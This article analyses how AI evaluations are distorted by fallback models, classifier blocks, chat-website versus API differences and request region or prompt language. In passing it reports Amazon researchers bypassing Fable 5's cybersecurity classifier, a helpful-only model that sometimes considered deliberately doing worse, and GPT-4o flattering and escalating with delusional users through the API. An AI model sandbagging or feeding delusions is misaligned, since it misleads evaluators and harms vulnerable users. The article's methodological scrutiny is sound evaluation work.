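Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the evaluator has switched fallback on. The main model answers 920 items and gets 644 right. The other 80 go to a substitute, which gets 40 right. There are three common ways to turn this into a score:

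| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every answer as served | (644 + 40) / 1,000 | 68.4% |
| Count fallbacks as zero | 644 / 1,000 | 64.4% |
| Exclude fallbacks | 644 / 920 | 70.0% |

The main model's own score on the whole test lies between 64.4% and 72.4%, depending on how many of the 80 redirected items it would have answered correctly, and none of the three figures measures it. In general, if a test has *n* items, of which *m* go to a substitute, and the main model gets *c* of the rest right, its own score lies between *c*/*n* and (*c* + *m*)/*n*. The gap between these bounds is the share of items redirected, here eight percentage points. Repeating the test reduces random error but does not narrow this gap if the classifier redirects the same items each time.

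Excluding the fallbacks leaves only the main model's answers, but the resulting 70.0% is the model's score on the whole test only if it would have got 70% of the redirected items right, or 56 of the 80. There is little reason to expect this, because a classifier selects the items by subject. If the 80 items were advanced virology problems and the model could solve only 24, its score on the whole test would be 66.8%. If they were easy questions about cells and it could answer 76, its score would be 72.0%.

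Exclusion can also reverse a ranking. A rival model with no such classifier might get 660 of the same 920 items right and 30 of the other 80, for a score of 69.0%, slightly below the main model's 70.0%. On the 920 items that both models answered, however, the rival would score 71.7%. An evaluator who excludes items for one model has to exclude them for every model in the comparison, and can then draw conclusions only about the kind of item that remains.

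A hospital or other customer that will use the model with fallback on needs the score as served. A customer that will use the API without fallback, which is the default on Anthropic's API, should count redirected items as zero because it would get no answer to them. Excluding redirected items suits a comparison of several models on tasks they all attempted. To measure what the weights can do, the evaluator should report the range of scores or try to get access without the filters, which some vetted accounts have.

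The main model's own refusals belong in a separate category from the redirected items. That model produced them, so they count as failures under all three rules in a test of useful answers.

### How evaluators scored Fable 5

Before Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with Opus 4.8 as the substitute model and counted the substitute's answers toward Fable 5's score. Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, the firm's combined score over ten benchmarks, with 64.9. About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam the share was 9%, and Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. On GDPval-AA, a test of practical office work, only 2% of tasks involved a fallback.

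A reader can work out a rough range for a model's own score from just the score as served and the share of questions answered by a substitute. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of Humanity's Last Exam in place of Fable 5, so it contributed between zero and nine of the 53 points. Fable 5's own score on the whole exam therefore lies between 44% and 62%. It would be 44% only if Opus 4.8 answered every redirected question correctly and Fable 5 would have answered none of them correctly, which is very unlikely because Opus 4.8 gets fewer than half of the exam's questions right. Artificial Analysis could narrow the range by publishing how many of the redirected questions Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

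Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond, the science exam that Epoch AI used to compare providers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the score was 55.56% when Vals AI counted refused questions as failures, which would have dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the tasks in the index triggered the classifiers.

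The drop on GPQA-Diamond means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered almost 38% of the questions. Normally, an outsider could not tell which of the two scores was closer to Fable 5's own ability, but Mythos 5 has the same weights and fewer filters, and Anthropic reports that it scored 94.1%. The two companies may have used different settings, but the blended score was clearly close to what the weights can do. It came close only because Opus 4.8 is also good at this exam. The score with zeros, 55.56%, was far too low and mostly reflects how much of the exam the classifiers flagged.

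For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores and the number of tasks in which a substitute took part. From these figures it is possible to calculate the other results:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tasks with a fallback | As served | Fallbacks as zero | Fallbacks excluded | Range for Fable 5.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
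| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

Terminal-Bench tests coding tasks on a computer's command line, and any of the scoring rules gives a usable estimate of the model's skill at them. On SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of four. Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks on which the classifiers did not intervene, but it is unclear whether those tasks were typical of the rest. The range of scores is so wide that the test provides almost no information about the weights. The 22.9% score is still useful to a customer who would run the same kind of tasks with the same substitutes.

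Anthropic's own results illustrate how switching to a fallback model in the middle of a task can lower a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, each over 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the work. If Opus had trailed Mythos 5 on those trials by its overall margin of 5.3 points, Fable 5 would have scored only about one point below Mythos 5, but the actual gap was 3.7 points. Perhaps the redirected tasks were unusually hard for Opus, or it did worse because it took over half-finished work, though with this many trials the difference could also be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software and rarely involves hacking, Fable 5 scored 95% and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%.

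Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5. In this benchmark, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, which falls within a category that the cybersecurity classifiers block. If a classifier redirects every task to another model, the main model's score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so leaving out the score was reasonable.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it also scored the other models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, which makes the exclusion fair because every model is compared on the same tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The pass rate for Fable 5 was 17.6% on the tasks that Opus took over and 22.0% on all tasks, compared with 24.0% on all tasks for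 GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 with or without the tasks that Opus took over, so the classifiers explain only part of the gap. The article also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, but the three pass rates for Fable 5 are consistent only if Opus took over about 15% of the tasks. The two figures may count different things, so the breakdown is less certain than the overall result.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, did not produce a verified score for Fable 5 because of a data retention rule, so there was no score for a classifier to affect. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the foundation was unwilling to expose its private questions.

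Published fallback rates use different units, so they cannot be compared directly. Anthropic's figure of under 5% refers to sessions, and the 8% from Artificial Analysis refers to tasks. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that substitutes wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The last two figures do not show that fallbacks halved, because tasks vary in length and a substitute may write only part of one.

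A fallback to another model may also raise the score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 a score of 63 on its index and Fable 5 a score of 62. By then, Opus 5 was answering flagged biology questions in place of Fable 5, and on some tests it could have answered more of them correctly than Fable 5 would have. A score that counts the substitute's answers would then overstate Fable 5's ability.

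### When a block makes a model look safe

In a safety test, the evaluator often sends harmful requests and counts how many the model helps with. A lower score is better, so blocks improve the result, whereas on an exam they worsen it. For example, a classifier might block 90 of 100 harmful requests in a test with fallback off. If the model refuses six of the remaining ten and helps with four, the service has given harmful help in 4% of cases. Without the classifier, the model might have helped with anywhere from 4 to 94 of the requests, so an evaluator who reports that "the model complied with 4% of harmful requests" is counting the classifier's blocks as the model's refusals.

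Excluding the blocked requests gives a compliance rate of 40%, which is also unreliable. The ten requests that got past the classifier probably looked milder than the rest, and a model may comply with mild requests more often. The direction of the error is hard to predict, because clever wording can also get a request past the classifier and mislead the model.

With fallback on, the same test mixes results from two models. Suppose the 90 redirected requests go to an older model, which refuses 80 and helps with ten. The evaluator then counts 14 harmful answers, only four of them from the main model. Anthropic uses fallbacks on the reasoning that a less capable model can give less dangerous help, so the other ten answers may do less damage. The evaluator should therefore also judge how useful each answer would be to an attacker.

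In its launch results for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques for bypassing safeguards. Anthropic also ran hacking tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress. These are good results for the public service, but they are not evidence that the weights lack hacking skills, since Mythos 5, which has the same weights, was the most capable model Anthropic had yet evaluated on such tasks.

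The difference between a classifier block and the model's own refusal matters whenever someone gets past the classifier. Amazon's researchers got past it within days of the launch and had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws. After a more serious bypass, the model's own training would be one of the few defences left. A test in which the classifier blocked nearly every request would have measured that training only on the few requests that got through.

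Blocks make a model look worse on a test of unnecessary caution, in which the evaluator sends harmless requests and counts how many the model declines. Anthropic found that its model very rarely refused harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and political bias, but the company was sending most biology questions to Opus 4.8 instead. A biology teacher could therefore find the service overcautious even though the model was not, and retraining the model would not fix that.

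To measure how much a model could help an attacker, an evaluator needs answers from the model itself, with as few refusals and blocks as possible. For most of its biological and chemical weapons tests, including the expert trials, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. On a small fraction of the biology tasks, this version still considered refusing or deliberately doing worse, but Anthropic concluded that this did not significantly affect its findings. Other evaluators who use such a version would still need to read its transcripts, because a deliberately poor answer has the same stop reason and model name as a genuine failure.

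## Chat website or API

People who open ChatGPT or Claude in a browser use a product the company built around a model. A program that calls the API reaches the model with fewer of the company's additions, so the same question can get a different answer. This happens by default when a question to Claude Fable 5 is flagged. Many evaluators use the API because it is easy to automate, and readers then apply the scores to the website they use.

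In 2024, the news outlet Proof News asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Claude firmly rejected the idea in the chatbot, but replied through the API that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". Anthropic and Meta also told the outlet that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs.

### What a chat product adds to the model

A chat website normally adds the company's own system prompt, which can set the tone and length of answers and tell the model how to handle sensitive subjects. An API request normally has no system prompt unless the evaluator writes one. Copies of the companies' prompts circulate online, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) warns that these may be incomplete or out of date.

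The website may also search the web before it answers. A model's training ends well before an election, so according to Miyazaki and Thompson's *Inside AI's election news diet* (2026), anything current about a race has to come from pages the model looks up. Through the API, the evaluator usually has to switch search on. Without search, a model may give a voter the deadline from the previous election. But on a science exam, a model that can search may find the published answers. Wang and colleagues could switch search off in ChatGPT and Claude but not in Gemini, so they instructed Gemini not to search.

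Some chat products remember earlier conversations, so in a test the answer to question 12 could influence the answer to question 40. Through the API, the model normally sees only the messages that the harness sends. An evaluator can turn memory off and start a new chat for each question, but Wang and colleagues point out that the company may still adapt answers to signals such as the browser fingerprint.

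The product may also choose the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) describe a router in ChatGPT that moves sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which they found no way to test programmatically at scale. The model that responds may therefore not be the one named in the website's menu.

Finally, a company can apply extra filters on its website or add material from other sources. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* describes how some AI platforms answer voters' questions from the organisation's election data, while others use the data to send voters to a site such as TurboVote. An evaluator who saves only the model's text could miss such a link.

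Because the evaluator sees different things through each interface, the records have to differ too:

| What to record | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated name requested and name returned | Name and mode chosen in the menu, and any notice of a switch |
| Instructions | Full system prompt | Any custom instructions, with the date and time, since the company's own prompt is hidden and can change |
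| Search and tools | Tools switched on, searches made and pages returned | Whether search was on, and which pages the answer cites |
| Memory | All earlier messages sent with the question | Memory and history settings, and whether each question had a new chat |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and token limit | Usually only the mode, because the rest is hidden |
| Answer | Full response, including the stop reason | Full text and a screenshot that shows any warnings and links |
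| Method | Harness and its version | Website or app, subscription, and whether a person or a program entered the questions |

Testing models through their chat websites is slow. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to operate the websites but limited it to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, one pass through a 1,000-question test takes 20 hours. They also warn that a company's terms of service may forbid such automation.

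### Whether websites moderate more

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat websites treat sensitive subjects more cautiously than APIs do. The researchers wrote 100 questions and statements, 20 in each of five categories: religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs. The questions included what happened in Tiananmen Square and how to kill the leader of the user's country. During one week in October 2025, the researchers sent each question or statement from California to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website, for a total of 400 answers.

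Two of the researchers together compared the API and website answers to each statement and decided which was more moderated. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, did the same. The models' instructions defined a more moderated answer as one that refuses, changes the subject, leaves out detail or adds more warnings. The researchers also wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every attempt through the API for stated safety reasons.

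The judges gave these verdicts, as shares of the 100 pairs for each product:

| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

In the remaining pairs, the judges found the two answers equally moderated or both unmoderated. The paper's abstract presents GPT-4o's 18% as the share of website answers that were moderated, which is a different quantity. GPT-4o found at least some moderation in 84% of Gemini's website answers and 75% of its API answers.

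The team also used a classifier that it had trained for an earlier study of moderation across countries. The classifier labelled each answer without seeing the other half of the pair. It marked 82% of website answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. It marked ChatGPT's answers as moderated more often on the website (86%) than through the API (26%), but Gemini's more often through the API (89%) than on the website (78%).

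Answer length also differed between the API and the website. Gemini's answers were longer through the API, averaging 2,333 characters compared with 1,746 on the website, while ChatGPT's were almost twice as long on the website, averaging 2,752 characters compared with 1,389 through the API.

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that websites consistently moderate more than APIs, and stress that all three judges' results lean in the same direction. However, the judges rarely agreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 for moderation between the researchers and the two language models. On ChatGPT's answers, the researchers and Claude Haiku gave the same verdict for only 14% of pairs.

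Chance could also explain much of the difference that two of the judges found. The researchers rated one answer as more moderated in only ten Gemini pairs and four ChatGPT pairs. GPT-4o did so in 27 Gemini pairs, split 18 to 9 between the two interfaces. If the interfaces were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. Claude Haiku's splits are far too uneven to be chance, but the instructions for both language models labelled the two answers, apparently by interface. The labels may therefore have biased Claude Haiku towards rating the website's answers as more moderated.

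The study collected only one answer to each statement from each interface, so it is impossible to tell how often two API answers to the same statement would have differed as much as the chat and API answers did. Random variation would not push 100 pairs in one direction, but it makes individual pairs unreliable. It also makes the study's comparisons between subjects unreliable, because each subject has only 20 statements.

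The researchers also placed their instruction differently in the two interfaces. Both received the sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements", followed by a request to respond. That sentence was the system prompt in the API but part of the user's message on the website, where the company's own hidden prompt presumably came before it. A model may give a system prompt more weight than a user's message, so the study cannot separate the effect of the website from the effect of the instruction's position.

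Even so, the study shows that the answers differed by interface, because the gaps in length are too large for chance and measuring them requires no judgment about moderation. It also offers some evidence that ChatGPT's website answers were more cautious that week, since the classifier found a large gap with no labels to influence it. It is doubtful that users got less information, because the researchers themselves saw almost no difference and a long answer can contain both more warnings and more facts. The evidence does not settle which Gemini interface was stricter. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the cause of any difference from outside the companies.

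### How much scores differ

Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison with tighter controls, on benchmarks where most questions have a correct answer. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, through both the API and the website. They asked every question five times through each interface, in a new chat each time, with memory off. They sent the paired requests within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one of them. They scored both sets of answers with the same software.

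All seven models had higher average scores through the API than on the chat website, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, with a mean gap of 3.4. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest gap, which was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The gaps varied much more on single benchmarks, and some results were better on the website. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API on a test of whether a model sides with the user in both of two opposite versions of a dispute.

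The interface sometimes changed which model came first. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API, but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% on the website. Rankings were least stable on benchmarks where the models had similar scores.

The websites were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites. An evaluator who tests a website may therefore need more repeat runs to measure a score as precisely.

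Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. Adding the circulating system prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the websites but hardly changed the accuracy gap. For the five models with available prompts, the average absolute gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect only for GPT-5.4 on one benchmark. An evaluator who wants a score for the website therefore has to test the website. The companies may also have used slightly different model versions for the two interfaces, which the researchers could not check.

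The API sometimes produces worse behaviour than the website. Kirgis and colleagues used another language model to play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. With GPT-4o, they found nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. The website also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the website did somewhat worse than the API. There were only 14 conversations for each model and interface, and the API requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that may have contributed to the differences. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models and reports less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API, although the researchers had thought that websites might have stronger safety restrictions.

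When tests are run on different dates, a change in the model can look like a difference between interfaces. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API endpoint with another project's August results for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the endpoint had the same name, ending in "latest", both times. An evaluator who tested the API in August and the website in October could easily have attributed this change to the interface.

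### The dispute over voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on voters' questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

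According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in a nonprofit's test because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website.

Both could be right. The website may have had safeguards that the API lacked, and Claude may still have made as many mistakes there, for example because it misread the pages it found. The word "comparable" could also cover a large difference if the nonprofit checked only a few questions on the website. If it asked 30 questions there and Claude got ten wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 19% to 51%. With 100 wrong answers out of 300, the range would be 28% to 39%.

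Many people ask about elections in Anthropic's own app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting in one week before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share at more than 5% on Election Day. An evaluator has to test the app or website to find out what those people saw. An API test is more relevant to people who use another company's product built on Claude, if the test uses that product's search settings and instructions.

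Gardner's summary gives error rates for only three of the seven products, and it does not break down results by interface or name the model versions. It also combines refusals, errors and missing answers into one figure, which was 32% for voting questions in Spanish and 14% for the same questions in English. A reader cannot tell how often a model declined to answer and how often a request failed.

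To settle the dispute, the nonprofit would have needed to put the same questions to Claude through both interfaces on the same days, several times each, and publish the error rate for each interface with the number of answers behind it. For every answer, the log would need to show:

- the interface, the date and time, and the model named in the response or menu
- the system prompt or custom instructions
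- whether search was on, and which pages Claude retrieved
- the full answer, with any notice or link to an official voting site

The search record would be especially useful. The nonprofit collected an average of about ten citations per answer across all seven products, so many answers evidently drew on web pages, but the average does not show whether Claude's API answers did. If they cited nothing, Claude was probably relying on its training data, and outdated deadlines would be unsurprising. If Claude retrieved a current official page and still gave the wrong date, a lack of search could not explain the error. Testers would also need Anthropic to name the safeguards that were inactive in the API, to check whether those safeguards prevented the same mistakes on the website.

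## Region: where the request comes from and where it is processed

Two evaluators can send the same prompt to the same API from different countries and get different results. Labeling a score "region: US" does not explain the difference, because "region" can mean where the request came from, where it was processed, the country of the account's payment method or phone number, or, loosely, the language of the prompt, as in "the German results".

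The request origin, processing location, billing country and prompt language can all differ in one test. Suppose a researcher in Berlin pays with an American card, runs the harness on a rented server in Singapore, and sends questions in Hindi to a model hosted in Virginia. The request origin is Singapore, because the provider sees the server's address and not the researcher's.

| Meaning of "region" | What to record | What it can change |
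|---|---|---|
| Request origin | Country of the harness's internet address at the start and end of the test, and any VPN, cloud server or gateway | Whether the provider accepts the request, and possibly which filters apply |
| Processing region | Endpoint address, region code, routing mode and full model name | Which models and versions are available, filters, rate limits and speed |
| Account country | Country of the payment method, phone number and registered address | Whether the evaluator can open and keep an account |
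| Prompt language | Language and script of the questions and system prompt, and who or what translated them | The model's own answers, and what a filter recognises |

### Who can reach the model

Location matters most obviously when a provider refuses to serve a country. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend an account used from a country that is not on its supported list. Travellers may have trouble logging in, and the unsupported-country error can appear even in a supported country. People who try to sign up or create an API key from an unsupported country can get the same error, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*.

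Providers can also block access because of the account's country, regardless of where the request comes from. OpenAI warns that it will block users whose payment method comes from an unsupported country, so an evaluator in a supported country could lose access because of a foreign card. Chinese chat services often require a phone number to open an account. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that some accept only mainland Chinese numbers, which are tied to identity cards. A VPN, which makes a request appear to come from another country, does not get around that requirement.

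The largest test of request origin is the study of moderation across countries that supplied a classifier for *Dual Standards*. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), collected over 700,000 answers from 15 models in 13 languages. They ran some of the models on their own machines and reached eight through the companies' APIs, using VPNs to send requests from 12 countries. They confirmed the VPNs' locations with a separate database, because VPN companies sometimes misreport them. Several APIs accepted the connection but replied that they did not serve the country:

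| Request origin | Hosted models that answered |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, US | All eight |
| China | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Russia | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 |
| Cuba and Iran | DeepSeek V3 only |

These results date from about 2025, and companies change their lists, so an evaluator should save a dated copy of the current one. A location error has nothing to do with the model's ability, so if a VPN drops halfway through a test and the provider starts rejecting requests, the harness should stop instead of marking the remaining questions wrong.

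### Where the provider runs the model

An evaluator can choose an endpoint in one country and have a computer in another answer the question. Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode*, from January 2026, separates the region, which determines the endpoint and where the company stores prompts and answers, from the deployment mode, which determines where the model runs:

| Deployment mode | Endpoint and stored data | Where the model may run |
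|---|---|---|
| Global | Virginia | Anywhere in the world |
| US | Virginia | Only in the US |
| International | Singapore | Anywhere except mainland China |
| Mainland China | Beijing | Only in mainland China |

In the US region, the model's name determines the mode. A request for `qwen-plus-us` stays in the US, while a request for `qwen-plus` to the same region may go anywhere. An evaluator who shortens both names to "Qwen Plus, US region" hides this difference. The modes also offer different models, so the two names may not refer to the same version.

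Global mode also has higher default rate limits, so a harness that sends questions at a fixed speed could finish without errors in Global mode but hit the limit in US mode.

Alibaba Cloud has since added Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong, according to its *Regions and service deployment scopes*, and Frankfurt offers a choice between worldwide and EU-only processing. Its *What is Model Studio* says that API keys work only in the region that issued them, so an evaluator who compares Beijing with Singapore has to change both the key and the address. AWS's *Regional availability by models* makes a similar distinction between processing areas, listing separately whether a model is available within one region, across a wider geographical area or through global routing.

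If the provider may choose among several places to process a request, the evaluator should record the allowed area rather than guess a city. Saving the request ID, a code that identifies each call, also helps. Alibaba Cloud advises users to record it when a call fails, because its detailed logs cover only some models in some regions and omit calls made before the user turned on logging.

Filters can also depend on the region. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* describes a moderation layer that is on by default and checks every request and answer on that service, which offers Alibaba's Qwen models. The check covers the system prompt and earlier messages as well as the latest question. A blocked call returns error 400 with the code `data_inspection_failed`, and the message often states whether the problem was in the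 input or the output.

Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio platform offers an additional paid content filter, which clients turn on in the request header. Its categories include political figures, sensitive political content, and content about Buddhism, Taoism, Christianity, Islam and Hinduism. Users can switch most categories on or off, except those Alibaba Cloud treats as red lines. They select a region before changing these settings, so a team that relaxes the filter in Singapore should check whether the change also applies in Beijing. On a test about world religions, a category left on by mistake could block a large share of the questions.

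An evaluator who uses this filter should save the header and the category settings with the results. Changes take two to five minutes to take effect, so if a test starts right after a change, its first questions may run under the old rules.

### Whether location changes the answers

To test moderation, Lipphardt and colleagues wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other risky subjects. Most were specific to one of the 12 countries. The researchers translated them into the study's languages, had native speakers check the translations, and sent each model a selection in every language from every location where the model was available.

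The researchers divided moderation into two kinds. Hard moderation is a complete refusal, an empty reply or a policy error, so this category includes both refusals and blocks. Soft moderation is an answer that avoids the question, leaves out details, buries the information in warnings or misleads the user. Three language models voted on whether each answer was hard moderation. For soft moderation, two language models and the researchers' own classifier voted.

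The measured rate of soft moderation depends heavily on the judge. The researchers' classifier found it in 54% of answers, while the two language models found it in 16% and 17%. Comparisons between locations are more reliable than the absolute rates because the same voting rule applies to every location.

Requests from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8% across locations. Lipphardt and colleagues found that Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other country except Cuba and Iran. They suggest regulation, culture or infrastructure as possible reasons.

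A simpler explanation is that the Russian average covers different models. OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable from Russia, including GPT-4.1, which had the lowest moderation rate in the study (20.6%). Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest (38.4%), was available. If only these two models were available in a country, the average would be 29.5%. Removing GPT-4.1 would raise it to 38.4% without any change in how either model treated requests from that country.

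The published figures allow a rough check of whether this could explain the Russian result. DeepSeek's hosted model had a combined rate of about 30%, if its hard and soft figures do not overlap. Grok 2's rate must lie between the study's lowest and highest rates. If location has no effect, the average for the three models available from Russia should therefore be between 30% and 36%. The observed rate was 33.0%, in the middle of that range.

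Lipphardt and colleagues report no adjustment for the missing models. They corrected their statistical tests for the number of countries compared, which guards against chance findings but does not make the mix of models the same in each country. Their data are public, so anyone could repeat the comparison using only the three models that worked from Russia. Until someone does, the Russian average is weak evidence that any model treats requests from Russia differently.

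The mix of models is less likely to explain some other results. All eight hosted models were available from both Germany and Brazil, but moderation of political content was 38% above average for requests from Germany and 34% above average for those from Brazil, in relative terms.

Comparisons within one model are stronger evidence, because a missing model cannot affect them. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example. On statements about German politics, it moderated over 50% of its answers to requests from India, about 35% to those from Germany and about 29% to those from Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil was statistically significant.

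Even this example is uncertain, because the Indian and Brazilian rates may be based on partly different statements. The researchers sent ten fixed statements and ten chosen at random from the 56 in the German politics set, each in about a dozen languages. Up to half of the statements could therefore differ between the two countries if the random choice varied by location.

There is also less evidence than the number of answers suggests, because a model that avoids a statement in German will often avoid it in Portuguese too. Twenty statements in a dozen languages give about 240 answers per location. If those answers were all independent, a gap of 21 percentage points would be far too large to be due to chance. If all translations of a statement got the same treatment, there would be only 20 independent results per location, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six.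 The effective number of independent results is somewhere between 20 and about 240.

The researchers also chose this example from among the most heavily moderated sets of statements. With eight hosted models and 44 combinations of country and subject, a few large differences would appear even if location had no effect.

Lipphardt and colleagues sent each query only once and left the models at their default settings, which usually include some randomness. They list the lack of repeats as a limitation and suggest asking each question five times. Without repeat runs from India, it is unclear how much Gemini's rate there would have varied between runs. Data collection also took about three months, so Google's filters may have changed between the Indian and Brazilian tests.

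The study tested only the apparent origin of the request. A person in India may also have an Indian phone number, payment card and app settings, which a VPN cannot reproduce. The researchers separately stated a location in prompts to Qwen 2.5, which they ran on their own machines, and found no significant change in its moderation rate.

In their conference slides, Lipphardt and colleagues report that location had a small effect, prompt language had a large one, and the subject of the question and the choice of model mattered most. Their paper's abstract is less cautious, reporting relative differences of up to 60% between locations. Its example compares German with Zulu prompts, so it concerns language rather than location.

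### The language of the prompt

Combined moderation rates in the study ranged from 22.4% for Portuguese prompts to 33.8% for Zulu prompts, with German at 27.6%. This gap of about 11 points is much larger than the gap between Russia and the average location. It is also harder to attribute to missing models, because the researchers tested every language on each model they could reach.

The ranking of languages depends on which kind of moderation an evaluator counts. German prompts had the highest rate of hard moderation, 13.3%, but their soft moderation rate was 14.3%, compared with 24.9% for Zulu. An evaluator who searched only for refusals would conclude that models were strictest in German and would miss the evasive answers in Zulu. The instructions for checking the study's results describe German as having the lowest rate of hard moderation, which contradicts the paper's results.

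Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models answer more cautiously in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text, and that splitting Zulu words into tokens may produce fragments that resemble forbidden terms. They did not test either explanation. The translation or the judging of answers may also have been worse in Zulu. An evaluator who compares languages should therefore ask fluent speakers to check a sample of the answers as well as the questions.

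Language can also affect filters outside the model. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues asked five Chinese chat services 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each question five times in each language and read the data passing between the browser and the service, which let them distinguish blocks from the model's own refusals. The table gives the number of questions that each service blocked at least once:

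| Chat service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five services blocked more questions in Chinese than in English, although the difference was often small. However, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. Translating a test could therefore change which questions a service blocks, even if the total stays the same.

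Some filtering also varied from run to run. Four of the services blocked the same incoming questions in all five attempts, but blocks on generated answers were much less consistent because the model did not always write the words that triggered them. In 349 cases, a service blocked an answer to a particular question at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. An evaluator who asks each question once in each language could easily mistake this variation for an effect of language.

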